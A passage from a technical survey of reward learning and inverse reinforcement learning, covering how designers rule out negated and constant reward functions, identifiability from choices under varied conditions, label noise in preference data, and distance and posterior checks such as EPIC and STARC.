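Another way to rule out negated rewards is to assume that more of some agreed good is better. If every candidate reward function must rise with money when everything else stays the same, the designer can discard the negation of any candidate that meets this requirement. But the requirement doesn't constrain how candidates treat the other things people care about. If a candidate rewards both money and free time, the requirement rules out its negation but still allows the function that rewards money and penalises free time.

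Applied to the poker hand, the anchor implies that Alice wants to win. If she is trying to lose, an agent helping her play will try to win, which is exactly what she doesn't want. The mistake is treating winning and losing as outcomes that differ only in money, when they also differ in how Bob feels. A designer can avoid it by including Bob's feelings in the description of the outcome, but then the anchor no longer determines which outcome Alice prefers. Applying "everything else the same" more carefully makes the assumption safer, but the assumption then rules out fewer negated rewards.

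Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use a stronger version. The designer describes each situation by features and knows whether each one is good or bad. After reversing the bad ones, every weight in the reward function is zero or positive, and the weights add up to 1. The agent then maximises its worst-case gain over an expert:

max over π of [ min over w of w·( μ(π) − μ(expert) ) ]

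Here μ(π) lists the total amount of each feature that policy π is expected to collect. The worst case puts all the weight on the feature where the agent gains least over the expert, so the agent tries to beat it on every feature. If the agent succeeds, it does better than the expert whatever the true weights are.

They tested this in a simulated car on a three-lane highway, where speed was good and collisions and leaving the road were bad. One expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and often left the road. An earlier method, which matches the expert's features, reproduced this behaviour and had 2.23 collisions per second. The agent that knew the signs drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. It did the same with no expert, so in this case its good driving came from knowing the signs. A fast expert who was indifferent to collisions had more influence. The agent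 matched that expert's top speed, because driving slower would have been worse if only speed mattered, but it reduced collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

Syed and Schapire advise a designer who doesn't know a feature's sign to include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces the worst-case gain to zero, and the agent copies the expert. Suppose the designer does this only for lane changes, not knowing whether they are good or bad. Any policy that changes lanes more or less often than the expert then has a negative worst-case gain. The expert's policy scores zero, and so does a policy that changes lanes equally often but has fewer collisions. These two policies tie under maximin, so the agent needs a second rule to choose the safer one.

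A wrong sign is harmful because demonstrations can't correct it. The agent drove faster than the slow expert because it took speed to be good. If the expert had been driving slowly for a passenger who felt ill, the agent would still have driven faster. The guarantee that the agent does at least as well as the expert holds only if all the signs are right.

### Trusted comparisons

Instead of making a general assumption, a designer can collect a few comparisons from someone reliable. These resemble the trusted states described earlier, where the observed reward is always the true one. If each trusted answer is right 95% of the time, relying on one gives a 5% chance of choosing the wrong sign. Taking the majority of three reduces this to 0.7% if the errors are independent. They won't be independent if the expert read the rating scale backwards, because that would make all three answers wrong.

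A few trusted answers can be enough to rule out the negated reward, because they only have to determine the reward's sign, while the untrusted data determine everything else about it. This works when the same sign applies to every topic. If annotators are right about tone but systematically wrong about medicine, trusted comparisons about tone will make the designer falsely confident about medicine.

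### Crowds that are right more often than wrong

Crowdsourcing researchers have studied the same ambiguity. Several workers label the same items, and the researcher has to estimate both the unknown true labels and how reliable each worker is. The standard approach goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), and early applications involved clinicians diagnosing patients.

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) studies questions with two possible answers, each equally likely to be true. Worker i is right with probability (1 + θᵢ)/2, so θᵢ is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Flipping the sign of every θᵢ and switching every true answer leaves the workers' responses exactly as likely as before. θᵢ corresponds to the rationality coefficient, and the true answers correspond to the reward function.

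Suppose three workers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so their θ values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The researcher sees only how often they agree. The first two agree 74% of the time, because both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 2% of the time. From such agreement rates the researcher can calculate Cᵢⱼ = θᵢθⱼ for each pair, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The first worker's reliability then follows:

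θ₁² = C₁₂C₁₃ / C₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So θ₁ is 0.8 or −0.8. The workers may be right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, or 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Bonald and Combes prove that the reliabilities are identifiable if at least three workers are informative and the θ values add up to more than zero.

Researchers usually remove the ambiguity by assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lists three common assumptions: every worker is right at least half the time, the workers are right at least half the time on average, or one particular worker is right at least half the time. Exactly half isn't enough, since guessing gives no information about the sign. The third option assumes the least about the other workers, but resolving the ambiguity then depends entirely on that one worker.

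Some evidence supports assuming that every worker is right at least half the time. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) cites observations that crowdsourcing workers are at worst random, and rarely adversarial, to justify assuming that each worker has at least an even chance of being right on every question. That assumption seems too strong for questions that exploit a common misconception, where honest workers will mostly be wrong.

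Even a true assumption may not be enough to find the sign in practice. Bonald and Combes show that the required number of tasks grows without limit as the total of the θ values approaches zero. If the reliability of the most informative workers stays the same, a total one tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many tasks. In their hard case, two workers are usually right, two others are wrong as often as the first two are right, and only the answers of the remaining, weakly informative workers indicate which pair to believe.

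### When more than half the labels are reversed

Preference data have the same threshold. Suppose people prefer the better of two options 73% of the time, but some of their labels are reversed before the designer sees them. The designer fits a difference in βR to the labels and assumes most of the labels are correct.

| Share of labels reversed | Labels favouring the better option | Fitted difference in βR | Comparisons for odds of 100 to 1 |
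|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 1 | 10 |
| 30% | 59.2% | 0.37 | 67 |
| 40% | 54.6% | 0.19 | 270 |
| 45% | 52.3% | 0.09 | 1,080 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 60% | 45.4% | −0.19 | 270, for the wrong sign |
| 100% | 26.9% | −1 | 10, for the wrong sign |

As the share of reversed labels rises, the fitted reward function shrinks to a constant and then grows again as a negation. When the share is near one half, the weak evidence can warn the designer of a problem. That warning is gone well past one half, where the evidence for the negated reward function is as strong as it would have been for the right one.

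*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found a pattern like the top half of this table. It randomly flipped labels in several preference datasets before training reward models on them. Accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. The models' confidence was more informative, because the probability they gave to the winning response moved towards 0.5 as more labels were flipped. But confidence close to 0.5 looks the same whether 45% or 55% of the labels are flipped.

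Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, tested both sides of the threshold. They simulated 100 annotators who compared 400 pairs of objects, with 10 annotators for each pair. One method treated all annotators equally. Another estimated how often each annotator was right while it learned the ranking. Its starting estimates either assumed that every annotator was perfect or came from each annotator's results on five pairs with known answers. The table shows the share of pairs that each method ranked correctly.

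| Average annotator accuracy | Equal treatment | Quality learned, everyone assumed perfect at first | Quality learned, starting from five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

When annotators were right a third of the time, the method that assumed they were perfect ranked 89% of pairs backwards. It did worse than equal treatment because it was better at recovering the ranking the annotators agreed on, which was reversed. Using five pairs whose correct order was known fixed this almost completely.

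The result at 0.5 looks better than it is, because an average of exactly one half gives no information about the sign. The score of 0.542 for equal treatment suggests that the simulated annotators happened to be right slightly more often than wrong, which was enough to point the other method in the right direction. Another random draw could easily have pointed it the other way.

Real datasets seem to be on the right side of the threshold overall. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label that a model disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons between assistant responses, and 20% in TL;DR, which compares summaries. Language models trained on the changed labels improved more than those trained on the originals, so the changes probably corrected more errors than they introduced. But if the checking model had learned from data that were mostly reversed, it would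 have disagreed with the correct labels instead.

Methods for handling noisy labels often fix the reward's sign in a way that is easy to miss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for reversed labels by assuming that the designer knows how common they are. It suggests tuning this rate by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out data. If the held-out labels come from the same source, a reversal rate of 30% with reward R predicts them exactly as well as a rate of 70% with −R. To rule out −R, the designer has to restrict the rate to less than half or test on cleaner labels.

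Other methods rely on the starting point to rule out the negated reward. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models how likely each label is to be reversed, and proves that its estimates converge quickly if training begins from an accurate reward model or policy. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) alternates between estimating the true preferences and estimating each annotator's reliability. Each round increases the likelihood of the observed labels until the estimates reach a local optimum. The reversed solution fits the labels equally well, so a bad enough starting point can lead to it, and further rounds won't correct the mistake. A designer can test for this with a few trusted comparisons, as Chen and colleagues did.

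Trusted comparisons don't help if annotators disagree because they want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual training process assumes that combining disagreeing annotators' answers recovers a true signal. If 60% of annotators want R and 40% want −R, a model of annotator quality will treat the smaller group as reliably wrong and count its reversed answers as further support for R. A trusted comparison from someone in the smaller group would make the model infer −R instead. Neither reward function is an error here, so the trusted comparison only determines which group the agent serves.

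## Data that identify the reward, and what they leave open

Even if the designer has a reliable sign anchor and knows the person's rationality coefficient β, many reward functions can still fit unlimited observations of the person's choices, because each choice reflects both the immediate reward and the situation it leads to.

A person moves between two rooms by pressing buttons. From either room, the left button leads to the left room and the right button leads to the right room. The discount factor is 0.5, β is 1, and in both rooms the person presses right 73% of the time. They may do so because they like the right button or because they like the right room.

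### The feasible set

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* works out every reward function that fits such a person, assuming entropy-regularised behaviour, in which people maximise reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. Choose any number v(s) for each state s. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy π:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that action a can lead to. Under the resulting reward function, v(s) is the value to the person of being in state s, including everything they expect afterwards. Since the policy places no limits on v, each choice of v gives another member of the feasible set. Three of them are:

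| Reward function | v(left), v(right) | Left room, press left | Left room, press right | Right room, press left | Right room, press right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 2.63, 2.63 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway | 2.63, 3.63 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rooms | 2.63, 4.63 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For example, pressing right in the left room earns log 0.73 + 2.63 − 0.5 × 4.63 under Rooms, which is zero.

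With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward.

Optimal behaviour leaves more open. The corresponding formula in Lazzati and Metelli is:

R(s, a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] − loss(s, a)

The loss is zero for actions the person takes and can be any non-negative number for the others, so if the person always pressed right, the designer couldn't tell a slight preference from an overwhelming one. All nk numbers can vary within limits.

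In a third model, people choose each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the return they would get by taking that action and behaving optimally from then on. Lazzati and Metelli show that v is free here too, but that the log of the ratio of π(a|s) to the probability of the most likely action in that state takes the place of log π(a|s). For our person, this gives the same feasible set. But if they pressed right 73% of the time in one room and 95% in the other, the two models' feasible sets would have no reward function in common, so a designer who picked the wrong model would exclude the true reward function even with unlimited data.

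### When the environment changes

Not knowing v is harmless if the agent acts in the same environment as the person, because changing v adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given starting state. From the left room, always pressing right gives a return of 2 and always pressing left gives a return of 0 under all three reward functions.

Now suppose someone rewires the buttons, so that the right button leads to the left room and the left button leads to the right room. The returns from the left room become:

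| Reward function | Original wiring: always right | Original wiring: always left | Swapped wiring: always right | Swapped wiring: always left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Halfway | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rooms | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Buttons and Rooms agree about every policy under the original wiring, but under the new wiring they are a negated pair and Halfway is constant. All three reward functions fit the person perfectly, so this results from the change of environment and does not require adding a degenerate reward to the set.

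The difference between Rooms and Buttons is a reward function. In the left room, it gives 0 for pressing left and −1 for pressing right. In the right room, it gives 2 for pressing left and 1 for pressing right. Under the original wiring, every policy starting in the left room returns zero. Under the swapped wiring, always pressing right returns −2 and always pressing left returns 2. A designer who wants to remove constant rewards therefore has to test for them in the environment where the agent will act. A test in the original environment would remove this difference and keep Halfway.

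### Changing the person's circumstances

The designer can tell the three reward functions apart by watching the same person under other conditions. The table shows how often the person would press right under each one.

| Condition | Buttons | Halfway | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Discount factor of 0.25 | 73% | 68% | 62% |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 73% | 80% | 86% |
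| Only one press left | 73% | 62% | 50% |
| Swapped wiring | 73% | 50% | 27% |

Caring less about the future changes how often someone presses the button if they want to be in the right room, but not if they enjoy the button itself.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves a general version. Suppose the designer knows someone's policy under two combinations of discount factor and dynamics (the rules for how actions lead to states). Write γ₁ and E₁ for one combination and γ₂ and E₂ for the other, and consider functions w and u that satisfy the following for every state and action:

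w(s) − γ₁ E₁[w(s′)] = u(s) − γ₂ E₂[u(s′)]

If this forces at least one of w and u to be constant, the two policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant, because a change in the reward function goes undetected only if it takes the form of a free v term under both conditions. For the two rooms, either changing the discount factor or swapping the wiring is enough.

Observing someone under different conditions doesn't always reveal more about their reward. Suppose a commuter is at home every morning and at work every evening, whichever route they take. Observing them on different routes, or with a different discount factor, can't show how much they like being at home compared with being at work, because none of their choices affects how much time they spend in either place.

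The paper also tests the result numerically on a random reward function with ten states and five actions. Given only the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95, a fitting procedure was run from six random starting points. Each run found a reward function that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but was not the true one. When the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.25 was added, the procedure consistently recovered the true reward function up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

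Because the experiment used exact policies, it doesn't show how much data a designer would need. The amount depends on how different the conditions are. If Rooms is true, reaching odds of 100 to 1 against Buttons takes about 10 presses with swapped wiring, 38 observations of a final press, or 165 presses with a discount factor of 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.49, which is barely different from the original, it takes more than 100,000 presses.

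A designer can't set a person's discount factor, but can get a similar effect by giving the task a random chance of ending after each step. A fixed deadline also works. In the two rooms, if the reward function stays the same, the designer only needs to know how the person chooses with two presses left and with one left, and what the final state is worth. The paper proves a similar result for larger tasks where the person can reach every state and their actions vary enough in how they divide time among the states.

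All of this requires the person to understand the new conditions. Someone who hasn't noticed the rewiring will keep pressing right 73% of the time, and the designer will wrongly conclude that the person likes the button.

### Several people

The theorem also applies to two people who share a reward function. Lazzati and Metelli list work by Rolland, Viano and colleagues on several experts among the attempts to shrink the feasible set. With three or more people, no single pair has to identify the reward on its own. One person's environment might differ from the others' downstairs, and another's might differ upstairs, so each would remove part of the freedom in v.

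The assumption that two people share a reward function is strong. Suppose one person presses right 73% of the time under the original wiring, and another presses left 73% of the time under the swapped wiring. A designer who makes this assumption would infer that both like the right room, but one may like the right button and the other the left button. Sometimes no single reward function fits both people, and the designer then at least learns that an assumption is wrong.

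### Many chosen environments

Amin and Singh show what a designer can learn from someone who always behaves optimally, if the designer can build any environment. They assume that rewards depend only on the state, which excludes Buttons from the start. Their method has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states by elimination. Put the states in pairs, and in each pair let the person either stay where they are or switch to the other state. One environment can test every pair at once, so each round halves the number of candidates.
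2. Make the best and worst states permanent. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best otherwise. Adjust α separately for each state until the person is close to indifferent.

If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, a state is worth 1 − α at the point of indifference. Each new environment halves the remaining uncertainty about every state, so the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. The result is the true reward function up to a shift and a positive multiplier, unless the person is indifferent to everything.

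Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also study a designer who must choose from a limited set of environments. Their greedy method picks the environment whose least informative result would remove the most from the feasible set. To come within a given tolerance of the best reduction possible with n environments, it needs more than n, by a logarithmic factor.

The test used a 10-by-10 grid where the designer could only add walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best result from a single environment had an error of more than 5 for at least one cell. After 25 environments, the largest error averaged 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy method had reached 0.97 after 16 environments.

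These results are for a single estimate, which the designer selected from the feasible set using Ng and Russell's criterion. The criterion penalizes large rewards with weight λ, and it began to select the zero reward once λ reached about 1.

### Assumptions about the form of the reward

Requiring rewards to depend only on the state can identify the reward function without a second environment. In the two-room example, Rooms and its shifted versions are the only members of the feasible set that meet this requirement. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, if every action has only one possible outcome in each state, the observed policy identifies a state-only reward function up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them, depending on the action, or if both are linked to a third state.

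The designer can partly check the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. If it holds, the person in the example will press right equally often in both rooms, because each button leads to the same place from either room. If they pressed right 73% of the time in one room and 50% in the other, no state-only reward function would fit their choices. But someone who simply likes pressing the right button would also pass this check, and the designer would infer Rooms.

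If the reward function can change over time, the designer has a free number for every state at every time step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, propose two ways to reduce this freedom. The first is to assume that the reward function changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period as long as one reward function can explain it. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. The second is to assume that the rewards at every time step are combinations of a few unknown features. Finding the minimum number of features is harder, so they use a convex approximation.

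Suppose the person in the two rooms presses right 73% of the time until the final press, when they are equally likely to press left or right. Under Rooms, this requires no changes. Under Buttons, the person must lose interest in the button at the last moment, so the fewest-changes rule excludes Buttons. That seems sensible here, but people get bored, and the rule would systematically give the wrong answer for someone who had.

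### Comparisons and gambles

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ask which changes to a reward function would be undetectable from each type of data. The table applies this question to a fixed environment that the designer knows, assuming unlimited data and a correct behaviour model.

| Data | Changes that stay undetected |
|---|---|
| Optimal choices | Any v, any penalty on actions not taken, and any positive multiplier |
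| Noisy choices, β known | Any v |
| Noisy choices, β unknown | Any v and any multiplier except zero, including negative ones |
| Error-free comparisons of endless courses of events from the same start | Anything that preserves the order of their returns |
| Noisy comparisons of the same courses, β known | Any v |
| Noisy comparisons of single steps, β known | An added constant |
| Error-free choices among gambles over final outcomes | An added constant and any positive multiplier |

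If comparisons contain no errors or gambles, they can't distinguish returns of 10, 4 and 0 for plans A, B and C from returns of 10, 9 and 0, because both put the plans in the same order. The agent needs to know which returns are right if it can choose between B and a coin flip between A and C, which returns 5 on average.

Comparisons of single steps look like the best data in the table, provided people judge each step alone. The designer could ask whether the person would rather press left in the right room or press right in the left room. Buttons gives 1 more reward for pressing right in the left room, while Rooms gives 2 more for pressing left in the right room. If people also consider where the step leads, their answers again leave v undetermined.

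### Places the person never goes

So far the designer has known what the person does in every state, but recorded demonstrations usually cover only some states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that an optimal demonstrator's behaviour constrains the reward function only through the choices made in the states they visit. The rewards in other states can take any values that don't make going there worthwhile.

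Suppose the person starts in the right room and never enters the left one. They always press right, earning 1 each time, and would earn nothing for pressing left there. The demonstrations show only that the left room can't be worth more than 4, since otherwise the person would go there. The left room's two buttons could have rewards of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0 and 0. Within that room, the feasible set therefore contains a reward function, its reversal and a constant, even if the designer has excluded all three elsewhere, so the demonstrations give no guidance to an agent that starts in the left room.

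A noisy chooser eventually visits every reachable state, but this may take a long time. If the log-odds against pressing left are 10, the chooser presses left about once in every 22,000 presses.

The designer may also not know where untried actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define two sets of reward functions. The inner set contains those that make the demonstrator optimal under every transition model consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one such model. The true feasible set lies between them.

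If the only data come from a deterministic demonstrator, every reward function in the inner set gives the demonstrated action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. Suppose someone walks past a biscuit tin on the way to dinner because biscuits would spoil their appetite. Their true reward function gives more immediate reward for eating a biscuit than for walking past. But the designer has never seen anyone eat one, so the data don't rule out that dinner would be just as good afterwards. The inner set therefore excludes the true reward function and comes closer to restating the demonstrated behaviour. Data from someone who explores more can fix this by showing the effects of other actions.

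For worst-case choice, the designer should start from the outer set, because the inner one may not contain the true reward function. With limited data, even an estimated outer set can miss it. Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm that widens the outer set and narrows the inner one to allow for sampling error, so that with high probability the true feasible set still lies between them. The algorithm can also classify any proposed reward function as fitting, not fitting, or undetermined by the data. The guarantee takes a lot of data for long tasks, because part of their bound on the amount of data grows with the sixth power of the task's length.

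### What remains for the admitted set

In an endless task with known β, data can at best identify the reward function up to an added constant. This rules out every constant reward if the person isn't indifferent. Maximin can still go wrong, because finite data usually leave several candidates, and adding a constant to only one of them can change the maximin choice, though not the minimax regret choice.

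None of these conditions helps determine the sign of the reward. Someone who hates the right room and reliably acts against their own interests would match the Rooms column in every row of the table of conditions.

A designer deciding what data to collect could work through the following:

- Write down where the agent will act. If the environment and starting state are the same as the person's, noisy choices with a known β already determine how policies compare there, and a second environment adds little.
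- If the environments differ, list reward functions that fit the existing data and find where they disagree about the agent's options. Collect data on those disagreements first.
- Before changing the person's circumstances, calculate what each candidate predicts. Reversing what an action does may take ten observations where a slight change in the discount factor takes 100,000.
- Tell the person about any change, and check that they have understood it.
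- If the person rarely makes mistakes, offer gambles. Their ordinary choices reveal the order of their preferences but little about the strength.
- Cover the states the agent is likely to reach, including ones the person avoids. Exploratory data can show where untried actions lead, but someone still has to judge the results.
- Set aside some of the budget for the sign, and for the zero point if the agent will use maximin on raw returns. More observations of ordinary choices won't determine either.

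## Testing whether the exclusion worked

After pruning the set, the designer can check whether any degenerate members remain by comparing the members with a trusted reference. In a simulation, the reference can be the true reward function. Outside simulations, the designer doesn't have the true reward function and has to use a partial reference, such as a few comparisons from a reliable person.

### Correlation with a trusted reward

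The simplest check is to compute the returns of several policies under each member and correlate them with the trusted returns. Over plans A, B and C, the negated reward correlates with the true one at −1. The rival also correlates negatively, at −0.74, so discarding every negatively correlated member would remove a legitimate candidate.

A partial reference can avoid this. If the designer is sure only that B is better than C, the true reward function and the rival both pass, and the negated reward fails. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to check which plans the member reverses and whether the designer knows their order.

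This check can't find constant rewards, because their returns don't vary and the correlation is undefined. Looking for contradictions doesn't find them either, because a constant reward never ranks two policies in the opposite order from another reward function, as Skalse and colleagues note in their work on reward hacking. The designer can instead compare each member's highest and lowest returns, though in a large environment a weak search may miss a difference between them.

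### Distances between reward functions

Comparing rewards step by step is cheaper than comparing the returns of whole policies, but two reward functions can differ at every step and still rank all policies the same way. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC that allows for this:

1. Adjust each reward function by adding E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)] to the reward for moving from s to s′. The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The adjustment cancels any shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and any added constant.
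2. Find the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen mix of transitions, the coverage distribution.
3. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 between equivalent reward functions, 0.707 between uncorrelated ones, and 1 between a reward function and its negation. Step 1 turns a constant reward into zero everywhere, so its distance from any reward function is undefined.

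*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that gives constant rewards a position. To compare two reward functions, it replaces each reward with E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where S′ follows the environment's own transitions and V is the expected return from a state under some fixed policy, such as random choice. It then divides each resulting function by its overall size, unless that is zero, and measures the distance between the two. With ordinary Euclidean distance, every non-constant reward function lies on a sphere of radius 1, with its negation on the opposite side, at a distance of 2. Constants lie at the centre, at a distance of 1 from every non-constant reward function.

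For the three plans, the adjustment amounts to subtracting the average return. The distances from the true reward function are:

| Member (returns of A, B, C) | Correlation | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival (2, 5, 4) | −0.74 | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| Constant (0, 0, 0) | Undefined | Undefined | 1 |
| Nearly constant (−1, −1, −0.99) | −0.80 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Negated (−10, −4, 0) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Restates the choice of A (1, 0, 0) | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

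Both distances ignore scale, so the nearly constant member looks like a strong disagreement and can be recognised only by its small range. The restating reward looks close to the truth, although it doesn't distinguish B from C. To find members like it, the designer can write down the reward that restates the observed behaviour and look for members whose distance from it is almost zero.

The distance also depends on the environment. In the two-room example, the STARC distance between Buttons and Rooms is 0 under the original wiring and 2 under the swapped wiring, where Halfway moves to the centre. The EPIC distances are 0 and 1 if the coverage distribution follows the wiring, but 0.707 if it pairs actions with next states at random. The designer should therefore use transitions from the environment where the agent will act.

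Which transitions a test covers matters in practice too. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage for a maze task. It matches the true reward function except near a spot far from the goal, where it gives a larger reward than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward function was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's transitions, 0.017 on a random policy's and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward function.

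In the same experiment, one reward function learned from demonstrations had a distance of 0.78 to 0.93 from the true reward, depending on coverage. That corresponds to a correlation between −0.20 and −0.73, so the learned reward was closer to the negation of the true reward than to the true reward itself. New agents trained on it did as badly as those trained on Mirage. But the policy that the algorithm trained alongside it scored −5.05, so a designer who looked only at that policy would not have noticed a problem.

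Learned reward functions are also hard to measure with EPIC because it evaluates them on transitions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate (*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, 2022). In the STARC researchers' comparison of 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the researchers' own distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

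Sampling error can be large in bigger environments. In a simulated robot arm task, the same researchers estimated a STARC distance of 0.897 between the true reward function and a shaped copy, though the real distance is 0. Their estimate for the negation was 1.706 instead of 2. A designer who saw 0.897 might mistake the shaped copy for a constant reward function. It helps to measure a known copy and a known negation first, then compare the other estimates with those two.

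A designer should also check the sign convention. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) states that multiplying either reward function by any constant leaves the correlation-based distance unchanged. This holds only for positive constants, as Gleave and colleagues specify. A designer who relied on the broader statement would treat R and −R as equivalent.

### Posterior probability

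If the designer has a probability distribution over the candidates, they can add up the probability of all the nearly constant ones and of all those that reverse a trusted comparison. Suppose R, −R and a constant start out equally likely, β is 0.5, and the person keeps picking plan A:

| Reward function | Before | After one choice | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 33.3% | 73.6% | 89.0% | 95.8% |
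| Constant | 33.3% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 4.2% |
| −R | 33.3% | 0.5% | 0.003% | Less than 0.001% |

The designer should also report the prior probabilities. If β could be positive or negative in this example, further choices of A move the probability of −R towards the prior probability that β is negative, not towards zero, so the prior determines the final figure. If the designer removes rewards with a probability below 5% before applying maximin, the constant reward in the table remains after two choices and is removed after the third.

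With many candidates, the designer usually has to estimate these probabilities from a sample. If 1,000 independent draws contain no reversed reward, the share of reversed rewards is probably below 0.3%. But many sampling algorithms move in small steps from a starting point, so they may never get from R to −R, even if both fit equally well. The designer can test for this by negating each sampled reward function, along with β if its sign isn't fixed, and calculating how probable the result is.

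### Held-out comparisons

Another check uses trusted comparisons that were not used to build the set. If the trusted answers are right 90% of the time, the true reward function should agree with about 90% of them and its negation with about 10%. A constant reward function ties on every comparison, which counts as 50% agreement.

Twenty comparisons are enough for a rough test. A member that ranks options at random has a 2% chance of matching 15 or more of them, while the true reward function has a 99% chance. But among 1,000 random members, about 20 would pass, so a designer with a large set needs more comparisons.

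Real test scores are harder to interpret because a reward model's mistakes are not independent. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on labels with varying amounts of noise. With completely random labels, the average scores on two benchmarks were 53.2% and 45.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but scores in individual categories ranged from 37% to 67%. A model that has learned nothing about quality may still favour longer answers, for example, which would raise its score in some categories and lower it in others. A score as far from chance as 37% or 67% in one category is therefore weak evidence of reversal or success.

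One category stayed below chance throughout. It scored 37.1% with completely random labels and only 43.0% when a quarter of the labels were random. The second score is more worrying, because about seven in eight labels were then correct. The same model scored 65.5% overall, so an average over all categories would not have shown the low score.

A member can also score well by predicting what most people prefer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Models that never saw the user's profile scored 70–75%, because most people like clear and useful answers. A scorer given the user's actual criteria reached 98–99%. To test whether a member captures one person's reward function, the designer needs comparisons on which that person disagrees with most others.

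Adding benchmarks may not provide much independent evidence. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared five evaluations across 17 reward models, and every pair of evaluations had a correlation of at least 0.89. If all five evaluations miss the same flaw, a model with that flaw can pass them all.

The test labels can also be wrong in the same way as the training labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), paid labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, although the model mostly copied sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that labellers were mainly checking for copying because that was quick. More labels from the same people would have confirmed the learned reward. A designer should collect trusted comparisons from other people and give them time to judge carefully.

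### Uninformativeness

The checks so far look at individual members. Lazzati and Metelli measure how much uncertainty the whole set leaves for a particular task. Let x be whatever the designer must choose, and let L(R, x) be the loss from choosing x if R is the true reward function. They define the uninformativeness of the data as the worst-case loss that remains after the best robust choice:

min over x of [ max over feasible R of L(R, x) ]

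If x is a policy and the loss is regret, this is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves. For the running example, the values are:

| Set | Choosing one plan | Randomising allowed |
|---|---|---|
| R, rival and −R | 6 (plan B) | 5 |
| The same, plus a constant | 6 (plan B) | 5 |
| R and rival | 3 (plan A) | 2 |
| Rival and −R | 1 (plan C) | 0.8 |

Removing the negation lowers the uninformativeness from 6 to 3 and changes the agent's choice from B to A. If the agent can randomise, removing the negation lowers the uninformativeness from 5 to 2, and the agent reaches 2 by choosing A two-thirds of the time and B otherwise. Adding a constant has no effect, so the measure can't detect one.

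The measure's main weakness is that it also falls when the designer removes the true reward function by mistake. In the last row, this mistake lowers uninformativeness even further, to 1, and the agent picks C, which has a regret of 10 under the true reward function. A low value is reassuring only if the true reward function is still in the set, so the designer should check uninformativeness after testing the sign and never use it to decide which member to drop.

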